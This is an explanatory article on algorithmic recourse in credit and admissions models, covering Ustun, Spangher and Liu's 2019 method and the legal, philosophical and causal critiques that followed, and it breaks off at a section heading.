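# Critiques of algorithmic recourse and Berk Ustun's later work

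## What Ustun, Spangher and Liu proposed in 2019

Algorithmic recourse is a person's ability to change a machine learning model's decision about them by changing things within their control. Someone denied a loan by a model has recourse if, say, paying off some debt would get them approved next time, but not if only a different age or past would. Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu made the idea a research topic in 2019 by defining it mathematically and developing a method for checking whether a model provides it. Legal scholars, philosophers and specialists in causal inference soon raised criticisms, and Ustun later moved from advising people on what to change towards auditing models to find people who can do nothing to change the decision.

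### Refusals, notices and counterfactuals

Lending is the standard example. A credit model takes facts about an applicant, called features, such as income, number of credit cards, and missed payments, and outputs an approval or a refusal. The applicant is the decision subject, the person the decision is about.

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act already requires a lender to send a refused applicant an adverse action notice, usually within 30 days, that gives the reasons for the refusal or offers to supply them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB's) *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires the lender to give specific reasons, and they must be the principal ones. The lender cannot simply write that the applicant missed the qualifying score, but it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without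 adding that the residence was too short. The sample forms in CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* consist mostly of tick-boxes for reasons like this, and one of the sample letters gives "type of occupation" as a reason.

The official commentary also allows lenders to pick the reasons by finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed. This method doesn't account for whether the applicant could change those factors or how large a change they would need. Later policy has changed little in this respect. In a circular, CFPB (2022) reminded lenders that they must give specific reasons even when a complex algorithm makes the decision. The agency withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, according to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, but the regulation still stands. From January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that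 AI used to deny them a loan and let them correct mistakes, as Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. This helps people whose files contain errors, but it doesn't tell people with accurate files what would get them the loan.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a more useful answer, the counterfactual explanation, which states how a person's features would have had to differ for the decision to differ. In their example, an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 would have received it on £45,000. The lender can say this without disclosing how the model works, and Wachter and her co-authors hoped it would help people understand a decision, contest it, and see what to change.

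To find such a statement, a computer looks for an altered set of features $x'$ that lies close to the person's real features $x$ and gets the desired score $y'$. It minimises

$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

where the first term penalises missing the desired score, the second penalises distance from the real person, and the weight $\lambda$ rises until the score is close enough. Nothing here restricts $x'$ to what the person could become. In one test Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. For one Black student the method's answer was, in effect, that an exam score of 33.5 and being white would have produced an average prediction. As evidence that the model depends on race this is valuable, and the authors present it that way. As advice it is useless. They did note that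 the relevance of a counterfactual depends on whether a variable can change, but they left that to the judgement of whoever applied the method.

### Recourse as an optimisation problem

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, built the restriction in. They define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering actionable features, meaning inputs the person can change, such as debt as opposed to age. Some features move one way only: a person can gain a PhD but cannot lose one. For a refused person with features $x$, the task is to find an action $a$, a list of changes to those features, that solves

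$$\min_a \ \text{cost}(a; x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + a) = +1, \quad a \in A(x).$$

$f(x+a) = +1$ means that the model approves the person after the changes. The action set $A(x)$ contains all the changes that a person with features $x$ is allowed to make. It includes going from five credit cards to three, but not to half a card. The cost function measures how hard a change is, starting at zero for no change and never falling as the change gets bigger.

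If the problem has a solution, that solution is the easiest way for the person to get approved. If it has none, the model provides no recourse to this person, who will be refused for as long as the lender uses it. Proving that no solution exists matters as much as finding one, because an auditor who wants to tell a lender "your model shuts these people out" has to know that a failed search wasn't just a poor search. The 2017 method cannot establish this. Its search can get stuck short of the best answer, which is why Wachter and colleagues use random restarts. When it does return an answer, that answer may be a change of race, which leaves open whether an actionable route also exists. Ustun and colleagues also complain that the method considers only differences between people in the training data. That looks like a misreading, since the 2017 paper describes a search over synthetic points,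 but their main point does not depend on it.

An example adapted from a proof in the paper's appendix shows how a person can have no way to get approved. Suppose a model uses three yes/no features that an applicant can change and one that she cannot, a flag for a past default. It adds one point for each yes among the first three, subtracts two for the flag, and approves anyone with three points. An applicant with the flag can score at most one point, even with a yes on all three features she can change.

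Such proofs depend on the action set. Ustun, Spangher and Liu also prove that if features have no upper limit, a linear classifier with a single actionable feature provides recourse to everybody, because anyone could in principle change that feature enough, for example by earning more. They advise setting the limits loosely, to avoid wrongly concluding that someone has no recourse, and using the cost figures to identify models that offer only unrealistic recourse, such as raising one's income from $50,000 to $1 million.

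The method covers linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and approve when the total reaches zero. Since the contributions add up, an action succeeds exactly when its weighted changes make up the shortfall:

$$\sum_j w_j a_j \ \geq\ -\sum_j w_j x_j.$$

Ustun and colleagues define a finite grid of permitted changes for each actionable feature, always including no change. They assign a yes/no variable to every point on the grid and require that each feature take exactly one value. This makes the problem an integer program, a standard type of optimisation problem over whole-number choices. Commercial solvers handle these by discarding whole groups of combinations that cannot succeed or cannot beat the best one found so far. The solver returns either the easiest action or a proof that no permitted action would succeed. In the authors' experiments, this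 took less than a tenth of a second per person.

In the simplest cases, a solver is hardly needed to tell whether a person has any route to approval. One can move every actionable feature as far as possible in the favourable direction and check whether the total score is high enough. The integer program becomes necessary when changes constrain one another, for instance when a person may alter only one feature in a group, or when the goal is to find the easiest route. Ustun, Spangher and Liu also considered approximating a nonlinear model with a linear one near the applicant, but noted that this might find actions and could never prove that none exist. Ustun returned to this problem in his later work on reachable sets.

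### Flipsets, audits and the price of a change

The method gives each person a flipset, a list of alternative changes that would each turn the refusal into an approval. The program solves the problem once, rules out the combination of features it has just used, and solves again until the list is long enough or no combinations remain. Spangher and Ustun (2018), in the earlier workshop paper *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, explained that they offered several options because any one might be impossible for reasons only the applicant knows. One refused person in their credit data had five options, including raising the most recent payment from nothing to $790, raising the number of months with a zero balance from one to four out of six, and combining a $515 payment with two zero-balance months. Ustun and his co-authors suggested including such lists in adverse action notices.

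The method can also be used to audit a model across a whole population. An auditor takes the model's weights and a sample of people it rejects, solves the problem for each person, and reports what share have recourse and how difficult it is to achieve. This does not require knowing who would have repaid.

Costs need a common unit, because a dollar of debt and a credit card do not compare. The authors use percentiles. Write $Q_j(v)$ for the share of the population whose value on feature $j$ is at or below $v$. The cost for an audit is then the largest shift in any one feature:

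$$\max_j \ \left| Q_j(x_j + a_j) - Q_j(x_j) \right|.$$

A cost of 0.25 means that every successful action moves at least one feature by at least 25 percentiles. This measure is easy to interpret but crude, because moving one feature by 25 percentiles has the same cost as moving eight features that far. For flipsets, Ustun, Spangher and Liu use a different formula, which adds up costs across features and assigns higher costs to changes near the top of the distribution. It compares the share of people above the applicant before and after the change, on a logarithmic scale. Going from the 50th to the 55th percentile of income cuts that share by a tenth, while going from the 90th to the 95th halves it and so has more than six times the cost.

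Both formulas treat the same percentile shift in any two features as equally hard unless an expert reweights the features. They also treat a change in a feature as an action a person takes, an assumption critics challenged in January 2020.

### Two experiments on credit data

The first experiment used records of 30,000 credit card customers, with 16 features and a label for whether each person would default on an upcoming payment. Ustun, Spangher and Liu assumed that people could change their spending and payment patterns and gain education, and held everything else fixed, including age, marital status and overdue payments. They trained logistic regression models, a common type of linear classifier, at nine strengths of $\ell_1$ regularisation, a penalty that sets many of the weights to exactly zero so that the model uses fewer features. Developers routinely tune this penalty for accuracy.

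Test error barely changed across the nine models, but recourse varied considerably. Under the weakest penalties, everyone the model refused had some way to get approved. Stronger penalties removed actionable features and left a growing number of people with no way to get approved. Among those who still had recourse, the median person had to shift some feature by 39 percentiles, up from 20. A developer who picked the model with the lowest error could shut people out without noticing, even though another model with nearly the same error would have shut out nobody.

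Ustun and colleagues repeated the audit with different action sets and traced the lack of recourse to one feature, whether the person had *ever* defaulted on a loan. They suggested replacing it with whether the person had defaulted *recently*, since a default stops being recent as time passes. They did not claim that regularisation harms recourse in general, and one dataset could not have shown that it does.

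Their second experiment imitated a known problem in US credit scoring: young adults often lack the credit history to get loans, and so are scarce in the data from which lenders build the next model. The givemecredit dataset covers 150,000 people and 10 features, with a label for financial distress within two years. The authors trained one model on 112,500 people and another on the same group minus the 14,380 who were under 35. They set both to approve 10 per cent of people and used the same action set and cost function for both, so that the missing young adults were the only difference. The median cost of recourse for young adults was 0.14 under the full model and 0.66 under the other. Other age groups saw smaller gaps. (A third experiment, on 1,000 German loan applicants, found that costs can differ between men and women even when the model never sees gender.)

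The comparison is clean, but the absolute figures depend on choices about what people can change, and those choices vary. The first experiment treats a history of overdue payments as fixed, while the second treats the number of past late payments as changeable. The worked example on the PyPI page for *actionable-recourse*, the authors' software library, also allows total months overdue to change, although the paper treats that feature as fixed.

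One of the printed flipsets lists, among the "required" values for a 28-year-old under the full model, an increase from zero to one in the number of payments 60 to 89 days late. The model had learned a positive weight for that feature, presumably because the late-payment counts overlap in the data. The flipset is correct that falling two months behind on a bill would improve this person's score under the model, but it would be terrible advice.

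### What the authors conceded

Ustun and colleagues saw a version of that problem. If a flipset shows a rejected applicant who would have defaulted how to get approved without making them better able to repay, they will likely end up with a loan they cannot afford. Ustun and colleagues proposed, but did not build, a filter that would keep only actions likely to improve the true outcome as well as the predicted one, and observed that causal models would produce such actions naturally. They also pointed out that credit bureaus already offer score simulators, which provide this kind of information despite worries about gaming.

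A flipset also lists only the features to change and omits the rest of the model, so a person may follow it exactly and still be refused again because an unlisted feature has changed in the meantime. Spangher and Ustun had already noted in 2018 that the guarantee holds only as long as other features stay the same. The remedies proposed in 2019 were to add a list of features that must not change, or to recommend somewhat larger changes as a buffer. Either might help when a person carelessly lets another feature change, but they don't address the case in which following the advice itself changes that feature, which became the centre of the causal critique.

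The remaining concern for lenders was that outsiders could reconstruct a proprietary model from enough flipsets. Campaigners in Germany were already crowdsourcing data to reverse-engineer the Schufa credit score. Ustun, Spangher and Liu suggested working out how many disclosed actions it would take to rebuild a model, so that a lender could judge the risk.

Ustun, Spangher and Liu thank Solon Barocas and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, among others, for helpful discussions. Each co-wrote a critique published in January 2020.

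## January 2020: two papers on the assumptions and the value of recourse

Both critiques appeared at a conference in Barcelona in January 2020. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) doubted that lenders can give people useful guidance by naming a few features. In *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020) argued that recourse is a basic part of a good life and listed what existing methods would have to change to provide it.

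Barocas and his co-authors critiqued a broader class of explanations than those Ustun's method produces. They coined the term "feature-highlighting explanation" for any explanation that names a few features and withholds the rest of the model. The term covers the principal reasons in an adverse action notice as well as counterfactual explanations, including flipsets. The two kinds serve different purposes. Principal reasons are the factors that counted most against an applicant, which she may deserve to know even if she can do nothing about them. A counterfactual explanation describes changes that would get her approved next time, and may leave out the worst mark on her record because something else is easier to change. Lenders find both attractive because they can keep a complicated model, protect their trade secrets and automate the letters.

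### From features to actions

The critics' main example is a model with two features, income and length of employment. Suppose the lender tells a refused applicant to raise his income by a certain amount. He could move to a better-paid job, but that cuts his length of employment, so the lender may refuse him again even though he followed its advice. If he stays and waits for a raise, both features go up, and he needs less extra income than the lender said. The advice is inaccurate in both cases because the actions that raise his income also change his length of employment.

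The best advice also depends on timing. Suppose either $5,000 more income or six more months in the job would be enough for approval. If the raise would take six months of gruelling work, the applicant should just wait. If he needs the money now and can start a better job at once, income might be the right feature to mention. Barocas and colleagues see gaming as another result of the gap between features and actions, since the applicant can change a feature in a way the lender didn't have in mind.

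Ustun's action set excludes impossible changes and can include constraints that link features. But somebody has to know those links beforehand, and Barocas and colleagues doubted anyone could list them all. They concluded that the features would have to come from a causal account of the outcome, an idea that Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera later made precise.

### What a grade point costs

Most methods for finding the easiest change use the training data to set the scale for comparing changes, as Ustun's percentile costs do. A year in the job might count the same as $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's. The two lenders could then give the same applicant different advice, for reasons that have nothing to do with her. Barocas and colleagues would prefer to measure the actual money, effort or time a change takes, but these vary from person to person.

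Venkatasubramanian and Alfano illustrate the problem with university admissions. A model looks at an applicant's score on the SAT, a standardised test, and her grade point average (GPA), which runs from 0 to 4. It admits her if

$$0.5 \times \frac{\text{SAT}}{1500} + 0.5 \times \frac{\text{GPA}}{3} \ \geq\ 1.$$

A student with an SAT score of 1200 and a GPA of 3.0 reaches only 0.9. She can make up the difference with 300 more SAT points or 0.6 more GPA points. Let $w$ be the number of SAT points that are as hard to gain as one full GPA point. Raising her GPA by 0.6 is then as hard as gaining $0.6w$ SAT points, so the GPA route is easier when $w$ is below 500 and the SAT route is easier when it is above. Combining the two is never easier than taking the easier route alone, because the effort for each part adds up.

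The paper assumes that raising a GPA by 0.1 is as hard as gaining 10 SAT points, which makes $w = 100$. It then gives the cost of the GPA route as 600 and recommends retaking the SAT. But 100 × 0.6 is 60, so by the paper's own weight the student should work on her grades instead, at a fifth of the cost. A cost of 600 would require $w = 1000$. The error doesn't damage the argument, and it shows how easily a wrong cost can lead to plausible advice. Either route would get the student admitted, so she couldn't tell that she had been given the harder one.

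The philosophical point is that $w$ differs between students, because some do well in a one-off test and others find it easier to raise their grades. Using any single value therefore leads to the wrong advice for every student whose $w$ is on the other side of 500. Using an average or a percentile suits typical people but disadvantages unusual ones, and Venkatasubramanian and Alfano worry most about those who are worst off.

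Ustun dealt with uncertainty about costs by offering several options and letting the person choose. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano reply that this doesn't really address the problem. In their own example it does, because a list with both routes includes the right one for every student. Their complaint is fairer when there are dozens of features, because the program lists the lowest-cost options by its own cost function and may never show a route that is easy only for this person. They suggest using personal costs where the institution knows enough about someone, and several options where it does not. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) cites research in which users preferred personalised plans to generic ones.

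### Other goals and awkward models

Advice about one decision can also conflict with the rest of a person's life. Someone who wants to change jobs for better health insurance is unlikely to stay in their current job because a lender mentioned length of employment. But a higher income may be worth pursuing even when it isn't the easiest way to get the loan, because it helps with much else. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano add the case of an academic who fails to find a post. Research universities tell her to publish more, while liberal arts colleges tell her to stop publishing and build up her teaching.

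A person with other plans may also change a feature that the lender never mentioned. Ustun and his co-authors proposed giving people a list of features to leave alone, which would help but would reveal more of the model.

Barocas and colleagues also point out that lenders retrain their models when the economy changes or when borrowers start behaving differently, perhaps because of the lenders' own advice. A model may also be non-monotonic, meaning that moving a feature in the recommended direction doesn't always help. It might favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so that someone who overshoots the target ends up worse off. This objection mostly doesn't apply to Ustun's linear classifiers, because increasing a given input always moves the score in the same direction, but it does apply to many other models.

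Finally, lenders set interest rates as well as approving or refusing loans. A borrower who wants only a low-interest loan may be told that a higher income would get her approved. She may not realise that this applies to a high-interest loan, and that she would have to pay off debt to get the low-interest one.

### The autonomy paradox

Lenders could avoid some of these mistakes if they knew about an applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call the resulting problem the autonomy paradox. The explanation is supposed to give people back some control over their lives, but the lender can tailor it only by intruding further into those lives, and privacy is itself part of autonomy. Barocas and colleagues draw on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that information should move only in ways that fit the setting it comes from. If lenders study social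 media, for example, people will start to choose or hide their friends with their credit in mind.

They don't claim the exchange is always bad. People tell lawyers very private things and follow advice they only half understand, and hardly anyone sees this as a loss of autonomy. But a lawyer, unlike a lender, has to act in the client's interest.

Partial disclosure gives the lender new power. The lender chooses which features to mention, how to estimate the difficulty of each change, and which interest rate the advice should aim for. It could pick the rate that earns it the most. Applicants would depend less on these choices if they could see many options, or try out changes in a simulator like the one Credit Karma offers. But lenders who worry about outsiders reconstructing the model are unlikely to allow much exploration.

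Barocas and colleagues propose that lenders should at least disclose how they generate their explanations, and that the law should require it. They also propose that legislators consider fiduciary duties, which would oblige lenders to give advice in the applicant's best interests, as lawyers must. Such a duty could stop a lender from steering people towards expensive loans, and it would make it less risky for applicants to share private information. However, the lender would still need a way to learn which applicants have small children or a sick parent.

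Their last proposal was to find out what people do with explanations, by tracking which routes worked for earlier applicants and by talking to the people affected. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) reported three experiments on this question. Participants played career counsellors to students a company had rejected for internships. They chose up to four courses for each student, aiming to get the student accepted in as few semesters as possible. They sometimes saw a counterfactual explanation and otherwise saw a ranked list of the three skills that mattered most. Neither explanation took account of when the courses ran.

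In the first experiment, with 100 participants, the two formats led to similar acceptance rates, 78.5 per cent with counterfactuals and 77.2 per cent with ranked lists. They differed when the timetable clashed with the advice. The researchers had arranged these timetables so that anyone who followed the counterfactual exactly would need three semesters, the maximum, although it was possible to finish in two. Most people followed it anyway, and successful plans took an average of 2.90 semesters with counterfactuals, compared with 2.47 with lists. Even so, 74 per cent of participants preferred counterfactuals.

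Another experiment comes closer to a flipset, because participants saw two counterfactuals at once. Acceptance rose to 88.1 per cent, compared with 72.3 per cent with lists. Participants also finished sooner than with lists when one of the two options fitted the timetable, but took longer when neither did. Offering several options seems to help as long as one of them suits the person. This is still weak evidence about real applicants. The participants were planning for fictional students, and their ranked lists were more useful than a typical adverse action notice, since everyone knew that more of each skill would help.

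### Why recourse might matter

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano begin their defence of recourse with the way people plan. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to get to a well-paid job, and the job to look after a family. A refusal upsets the whole plan, and people who expect refusals they can't reverse have little reason to make such plans. Small setbacks can have large effects. In a New Jersey study they cite, 42 per cent of people with suspended driving licences lost their jobs.

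To explain what such people lack, the authors turn to the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that many of the things we value are modally robust, meaning that they reliably provide some benefit across a range of possible circumstances as well as in the actual ones. A friend, for example, favours you now and would still do so if it became inconvenient. On this account, recourse is a lasting power to reverse harmful decisions, and getting one refusal overturned is a single use of that power. People who know they have it can make long-term plans and have grounds to trust the institutions those plans depend on.

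Pettit's theory is consequentialist, so the paper adds a Kantian argument for readers who reject consequentialism. Kant bases human dignity on the capacity to choose one's own goals and direct one's own life. Both require long-term planning, and people can plan around an institution's rules only if they can find out what would change the result. Respect for their dignity is therefore a reason to tell them.

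Recourse in the philosophical sense is a higher standard than the 2019 test, under which a person has recourse if they can change the output of one fixed model. The person must still have recourse if the data contain errors, they fall ill or the lender updates its model.

### Appeals and help from others

Some refusals are based on false records. If a lender's file wrongly shows a default, the applicant may receive a flipset that recommends what she has already done, when she needs an appeal. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano suggest a letter that names an authority to contact if the applicant already meets the conditions, and otherwise gives a deadline for meeting them.

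*The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* counts appeals as part of recourse in a broad sense. Alfano (2023), in a summary with the same title, gives the example of Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme that led to nearly half a million false accusations of welfare fraud. Its victims needed someone to correct the record, and advice on improving their finances would have been insulting. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) draws a sharper distinction between recourse, which aims to change a future decision, and contesting, which aims to change a past one. That usage seems better, because a person who was right all along shouldn't have to change anything.

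Even with accurate data, somebody has to decide what people can change. Ustun and his co-authors treated debt as actionable, but some Americans have student loans so large that they may never pay them down, and bankruptcy rarely cancels such loans. An undocumented immigrant may be unable to open a savings account. The action set $A(x)$ can in principle differ from person to person, so the mathematics allows for these cases. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano object to letting software designers decide what counts as actionable, and would give that decision to panels of experts and affected people.

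They also object to the assumption that each person acts alone. If an insurer refuses to pay for a "non-routine" treatment for a hospital patient on morphine, they argue, family and friends should be able to challenge the decision on the patient's behalf. They therefore want a role for fiduciaries, such as relatives or court-appointed representatives, and suggest that the cost function could use the representative's costs in place of the patient's. Barocas and colleagues would instead place the fiduciary duty on the lender. An independent representative has no stake in selling the loan, but someone would have to pay for one.

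### Costly advice and changing rules

Sometimes even the easiest route is too burdensome to expect someone to take. A would-be pilot with poor eyesight, for example, might qualify only after risky surgery. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano fear that recommending the surgery implies that those who decline it have only themselves to blame. They propose setting a threshold above which the letter would still describe the easiest route but would warn that it is probably too burdensome. If many people's easiest routes exceeded the threshold, that would suggest a problem in society at large.

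Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022), in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, are wary of such warnings because institutions seldom know what a person can manage and may discourage someone who could have succeeded. They treat recourse as a recommendation problem, more like suggesting films than explaining a model. They judge recommendations using economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which asks what people are actually free to do given their resources and circumstances. Two people with the same income may have different options because one is ill or faces discrimination. Good advice would therefore include options that take different amounts of time and money. This improves on a single cost function, but institutions would still have difficulty finding out what each person can do.

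Rules can also change while a person is working to meet them. A student might spend a year retaking classes to reach the GPA cutoff for a computer science course, and then the university raises it. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano borrow two remedies from law. US law forbids *ex post facto* laws, which apply retroactively, from disadvantaging an accused person. By analogy, a flipset should stay valid forever or until a stated expiry date, even if the model changes. Under the European principle of *lex mitior*, the milder rule applies. The student would keep the old cutoff if the university raised it and get the new one if the university lowered it. If neither rule were clearly milder, she would choose between them.

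Either remedy would let people plan, but only the institution that makes the decision can offer it. An outside adviser can only warn that the rules may change. However, a lender may have retrained its model because it learned that certain borrowers tend to default. Honouring old advice would then mean making loans it expects to fail, although expiry dates limit that risk.

### The red herring objection

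Venkatasubramanian and Alfano expected many readers to call recourse a red herring. These readers would argue that people would have less need to reverse decisions if their lives were less precarious. They would also object that recourse gives individuals yet another task, and that the people with the greatest need for it often have the least time, money and energy to use it.

The authors reply that societies can reduce precarity and improve recourse at the same time. They add that recourse already exists but is unequally distributed. Rich people pay lawyers to cancel parking tickets, and well-connected people call in favours to get jobs. The authors want to spread this advantage more fairly. But the people in these examples use appeals and influence rather than changing their features to satisfy a model, so the examples support better access to lawyers and officials more than they support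 flipsets. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) makes the related point that recourse usually begins after someone else has fixed the goal, such as credit or admission.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, develop the worry about blame into a case against using recourse as an explanation. In their example, a bank refuses a 65-year-old mainly because he is close to retirement, but tells him that he would have got the loan with $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income. The statement is true but hides the reason he might want to challenge, and it shifts responsibility from the bank to him. A model can yield thousands of counterfactuals for one decision, so a company can search for those that make it look good. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare this to researchers trying analyses until one gives a significant result.

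They would still allow actionable advice, as long as the institution labels it as a recommendation and also gives the main reason for the decision. If the flipset were included in an adverse action notice, as Ustun and his co-authors had suggested, the 65-year-old would learn that his age affected the decision as well as his debt.

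## The causal critique: changing one feature changes others

Barocas and colleagues had warned that an action which changes one feature may change others. In *Algorithmic Recourse* (February 2020), Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera turned that warning into a mathematical critique of Ustun's method. They objected that the method treats the difference between two sets of features as a list of things to do, as if every feature stayed the same unless the person changed it.

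The method also assumes that leaving a feature alone takes no effort, but Karimi and colleagues point out that it sometimes does. For example, someone who had to earn more without letting their bank balance grow would have to spend the entire raise.

### Predicting what an action will do

Their alternative uses a structural causal model, a set of equations that state how some variables produce others. In their loan example the variables are an applicant's salary $X_1$ and bank balance $X_2$:

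$$X_1 := U_1, \qquad X_2 := 0.3\,X_1 + U_2.$$

People save 30 per cent of their salary, and the background term $U_2$ covers everything else that affects the balance, such as a gift or a high rent. In these equations, a raise increases the balance, but a deposit does not increase the salary.

An action is an intervention, which replaces one variable's equation with a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. To predict the result for a particular person, Karimi and colleagues use three steps from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Suppose the lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance is at least \$225,000. The applicant earns \$75,000 and has \$25,000 in the bank, so his total is only \$200,000. Would a \$10,000 raise be enough?

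The first step, abduction, works out the background terms from what the lender knows about him. His salary accounts for \$22,500 of his balance, so $U_2$ is \$2,500. The action step sets his salary to \$85,000. The prediction step calculates his new balance from the remaining equation, using the same background term, as 0.3 × \$85,000 + \$2,500 = \$28,000. His new total is \$85,000 + 5 × \$28,000, or exactly \$225,000, and he gets the loan.

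The recourse problem then becomes a search over interventions $A$:

$$\min_A \ \text{cost}(A; x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = +1, \quad x' = F_A(F^{-1}(x)).$$

Here $F^{-1}$ recovers the person's background terms, and $F_A$ runs the equations after the intervention. As before, the search covers only actions the person can take. The calculation gives a single answer only if the equations are correct and reversible and no hidden factor affects several variables at once.

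### Wasted effort and failed advice

A method that ignores the link between salary and savings would tell this applicant to add \$5,000 to his balance or \$25,000 to his salary. Either would get him the loan even with the link taken into account, because the deposit affects nothing else and the raise would also add \$7,500 to his savings, taking him well past the threshold. The older advice is worse only in requiring a larger change, and only by the paper's measure, which divides each deliberate change by the range of that feature in the data and leaves out the resulting savings. By that measure, the \$5,000 deposit is about twice as large a change as the \$10,000 raise.

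The measure would not suit an applicant whose parents readily give money but whose employer rarely gives raises. It is another of the data-based scales that Barocas and colleagues had criticised. The equations also leave out time. They add the extra \$3,000 as soon as the applicant gets the raise, but a real applicant would need about a year to save it.

In the other example, the advice can fail. A team growing rice wants a better yield and can choose where to put its paddy. A counterfactual explanation recommends higher ground, but the temperature drops by about 1°C for every 100 metres of height. If the cold cancels out the benefit of the height, moving the paddy won't improve the yield.

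For a linear model, a little algebra separates the two cases. Suppose a person is short by $s$ points and the advice is to raise a feature with positive weight $w_1$ by $s/w_1$. If each unit of that feature also changes a second feature, with weight $w_2$, by $b$ units, the score rises by

$$s\left(1 + \frac{b\,w_2}{w_1}\right).$$

The advice works if the side effect helps or does nothing. If it hurts at all, the person falls short, because the original advice recommended only the minimum change needed. In the loan example, the side effect is 1.5 times the direct effect, so the \$25,000 raise achieves two and a half times what the applicant needs. The side effect is negative for the applicant in the January critique whose better-paid job shortened his length of employment.

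### Two propositions and a test

Karimi and colleagues prove in Proposition 3.1 that people who change only the features the advice lists are sure to end up with the promised features only if the features they change affect no others. They present this as the condition for guaranteed recourse. That is slightly too strong, because the \$25,000 raise violates the condition and still gets the applicant his loan. The proof shows only that he won't have the features the lender described, and so can't rely on the lender's calculation.

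Proposition 4.1 states that the best intervention never costs more than older advice that works. This is because the new method picks the lowest-cost intervention among all the feasible ones that lead to approval, and older advice that is feasible and works is one of them. The result requires a correct causal model and the same cost function for both methods, and it does not establish the size of any reduction in cost.

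To estimate how much effort the new method saves, the authors used German credit data with four features: gender, age, the amount of credit and the repayment period. They fitted the causal equations themselves by linear regression. One risky customer was a 32-year-old man who wanted \$1,938 over 24 months. The older method's advice was to wait six years. The new method's advice was to wait one year and borrow \$800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. Following the new advice would take 42 per cent less effort. Across 50 refused people, the older advice required on average 39 per cent more effort than the new advice when the lender used logistic regression and 65 per cent more when it used a decision tree.

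These figures show how much effort people would save if the fitted equations were true. Nobody tested the equations on people who had changed their loan requests. Proposition 4.1 had also already shown that when the older method's advice works, it can't take less effort than the newer method's.

The paper's account of what people can change may be more useful than the test. Ustun's method treats a feature as fixed if the person cannot act on it directly. Karimi and colleagues separate features that can never change, such as race, from those that change only when other features do, such as a credit score. They also distinguish interventions that override a feature's existing causes from those that add to their effect. For example, someone who borrows money from family can keep saving from their salary, so the model should add the loan to their balance and still let their salary affect it.

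However, the paper assumes that each action intervenes on one variable. It leaves actions that change several variables at once, such as taking a new job, to later work. Ustun's later audits include some causal links as deterministic constraints on the action set.

### When nobody knows the causal model

*A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) reviewed more than 50 technical papers and found that the vast majority describe a profile the model would approve, without working out which actions lead to it. One reason is that finding the profile requires only the lender's model, while finding the actions requires knowing how the features affect one another, which lenders rarely know.

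Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera accept that this criticism applies to their method and to any other that recommends actions in the real world. They add that ignoring causes is also a causal assumption. A lender that tells someone to change one feature is assuming either that the features are independent or that the person can hold the others fixed without extra effort. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the older method avoids the problem, and later researchers have largely accepted it. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, for example, assumes that actionable advice must account for causal relationships. But the reply doesn't show that advice based on a poor causal model is better than advice based on no causal model.

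A follow-up the same year, *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020), proved that no amount of data can generally guarantee recourse without the true causal equations, unless the features a person changes affect no others. The proof compares two models with a hidden factor that is equally likely to take any whole value from 0 to $K$. In certain circumstances, one model sets a feature equal to the hidden factor, and the other sets it to $K$ minus the hidden factor. Both produce identical data across a population, even in a randomised experiment. But for someone whose hidden factor is 0, one model predicts 0 and the other predicts $K$, so using the wrong model gives an error of $K$. To tell which is right, a researcher would have to see the same person in two different circumstances at once.

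The authors therefore replaced the guarantee with a probability. One of their methods averages over many possible equations that fit the data. Another estimates the average effect of an action on people who share the features that the action leaves alone. Both require the expected score to clear the threshold with room to spare:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x')] \ \geq\ 0.5 + \gamma\,\sqrt{\text{Var}[f(x')]}.$$

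Here $f$ gives a probability of approval, and a larger $\gamma$ makes the advice more cautious. This is a more principled version of the buffer that Ustun and his co-authors had suggested.

They tested the methods on a simulated loan market with seven variables, where they knew the true equations. With a logistic regression lender, advice based on a fitted linear causal model worked for only 19 per cent of people. The smallest sufficient change only just reaches the threshold, so a small error in the equations can leave someone below it. The averaging method's advice worked for everyone, but required changes about 14 per cent larger than the best advice based on the true equations. Advice from the linear causal model worked more often with other lenders, for 80 per cent of people with a neural network and 94 per cent with a random forest.

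All the methods in this test started with the correct causal graph, which shows which variables affect which, and had to estimate only the form of those effects. The test excluded methods like Ustun's because it was unclear how they should treat features that change as a side effect. The experiment therefore supports caution about causal models more than it supports using one.

The background terms may also change before a person reapplies. The loan applicant's \$10,000 raise is enough only if his $U_2$ stays at \$2,500, so a rent increase would get him rejected again. The follow-up recommended averaging over similar people when such circumstances may change. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) models the second application as a new decision in which some background conditions persist and others change. It also offers ways to learn the effects of recourse from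 records of the same people before and after they act, which is the evidence the German credit test lacked.

### Improving the outcome as well as the score

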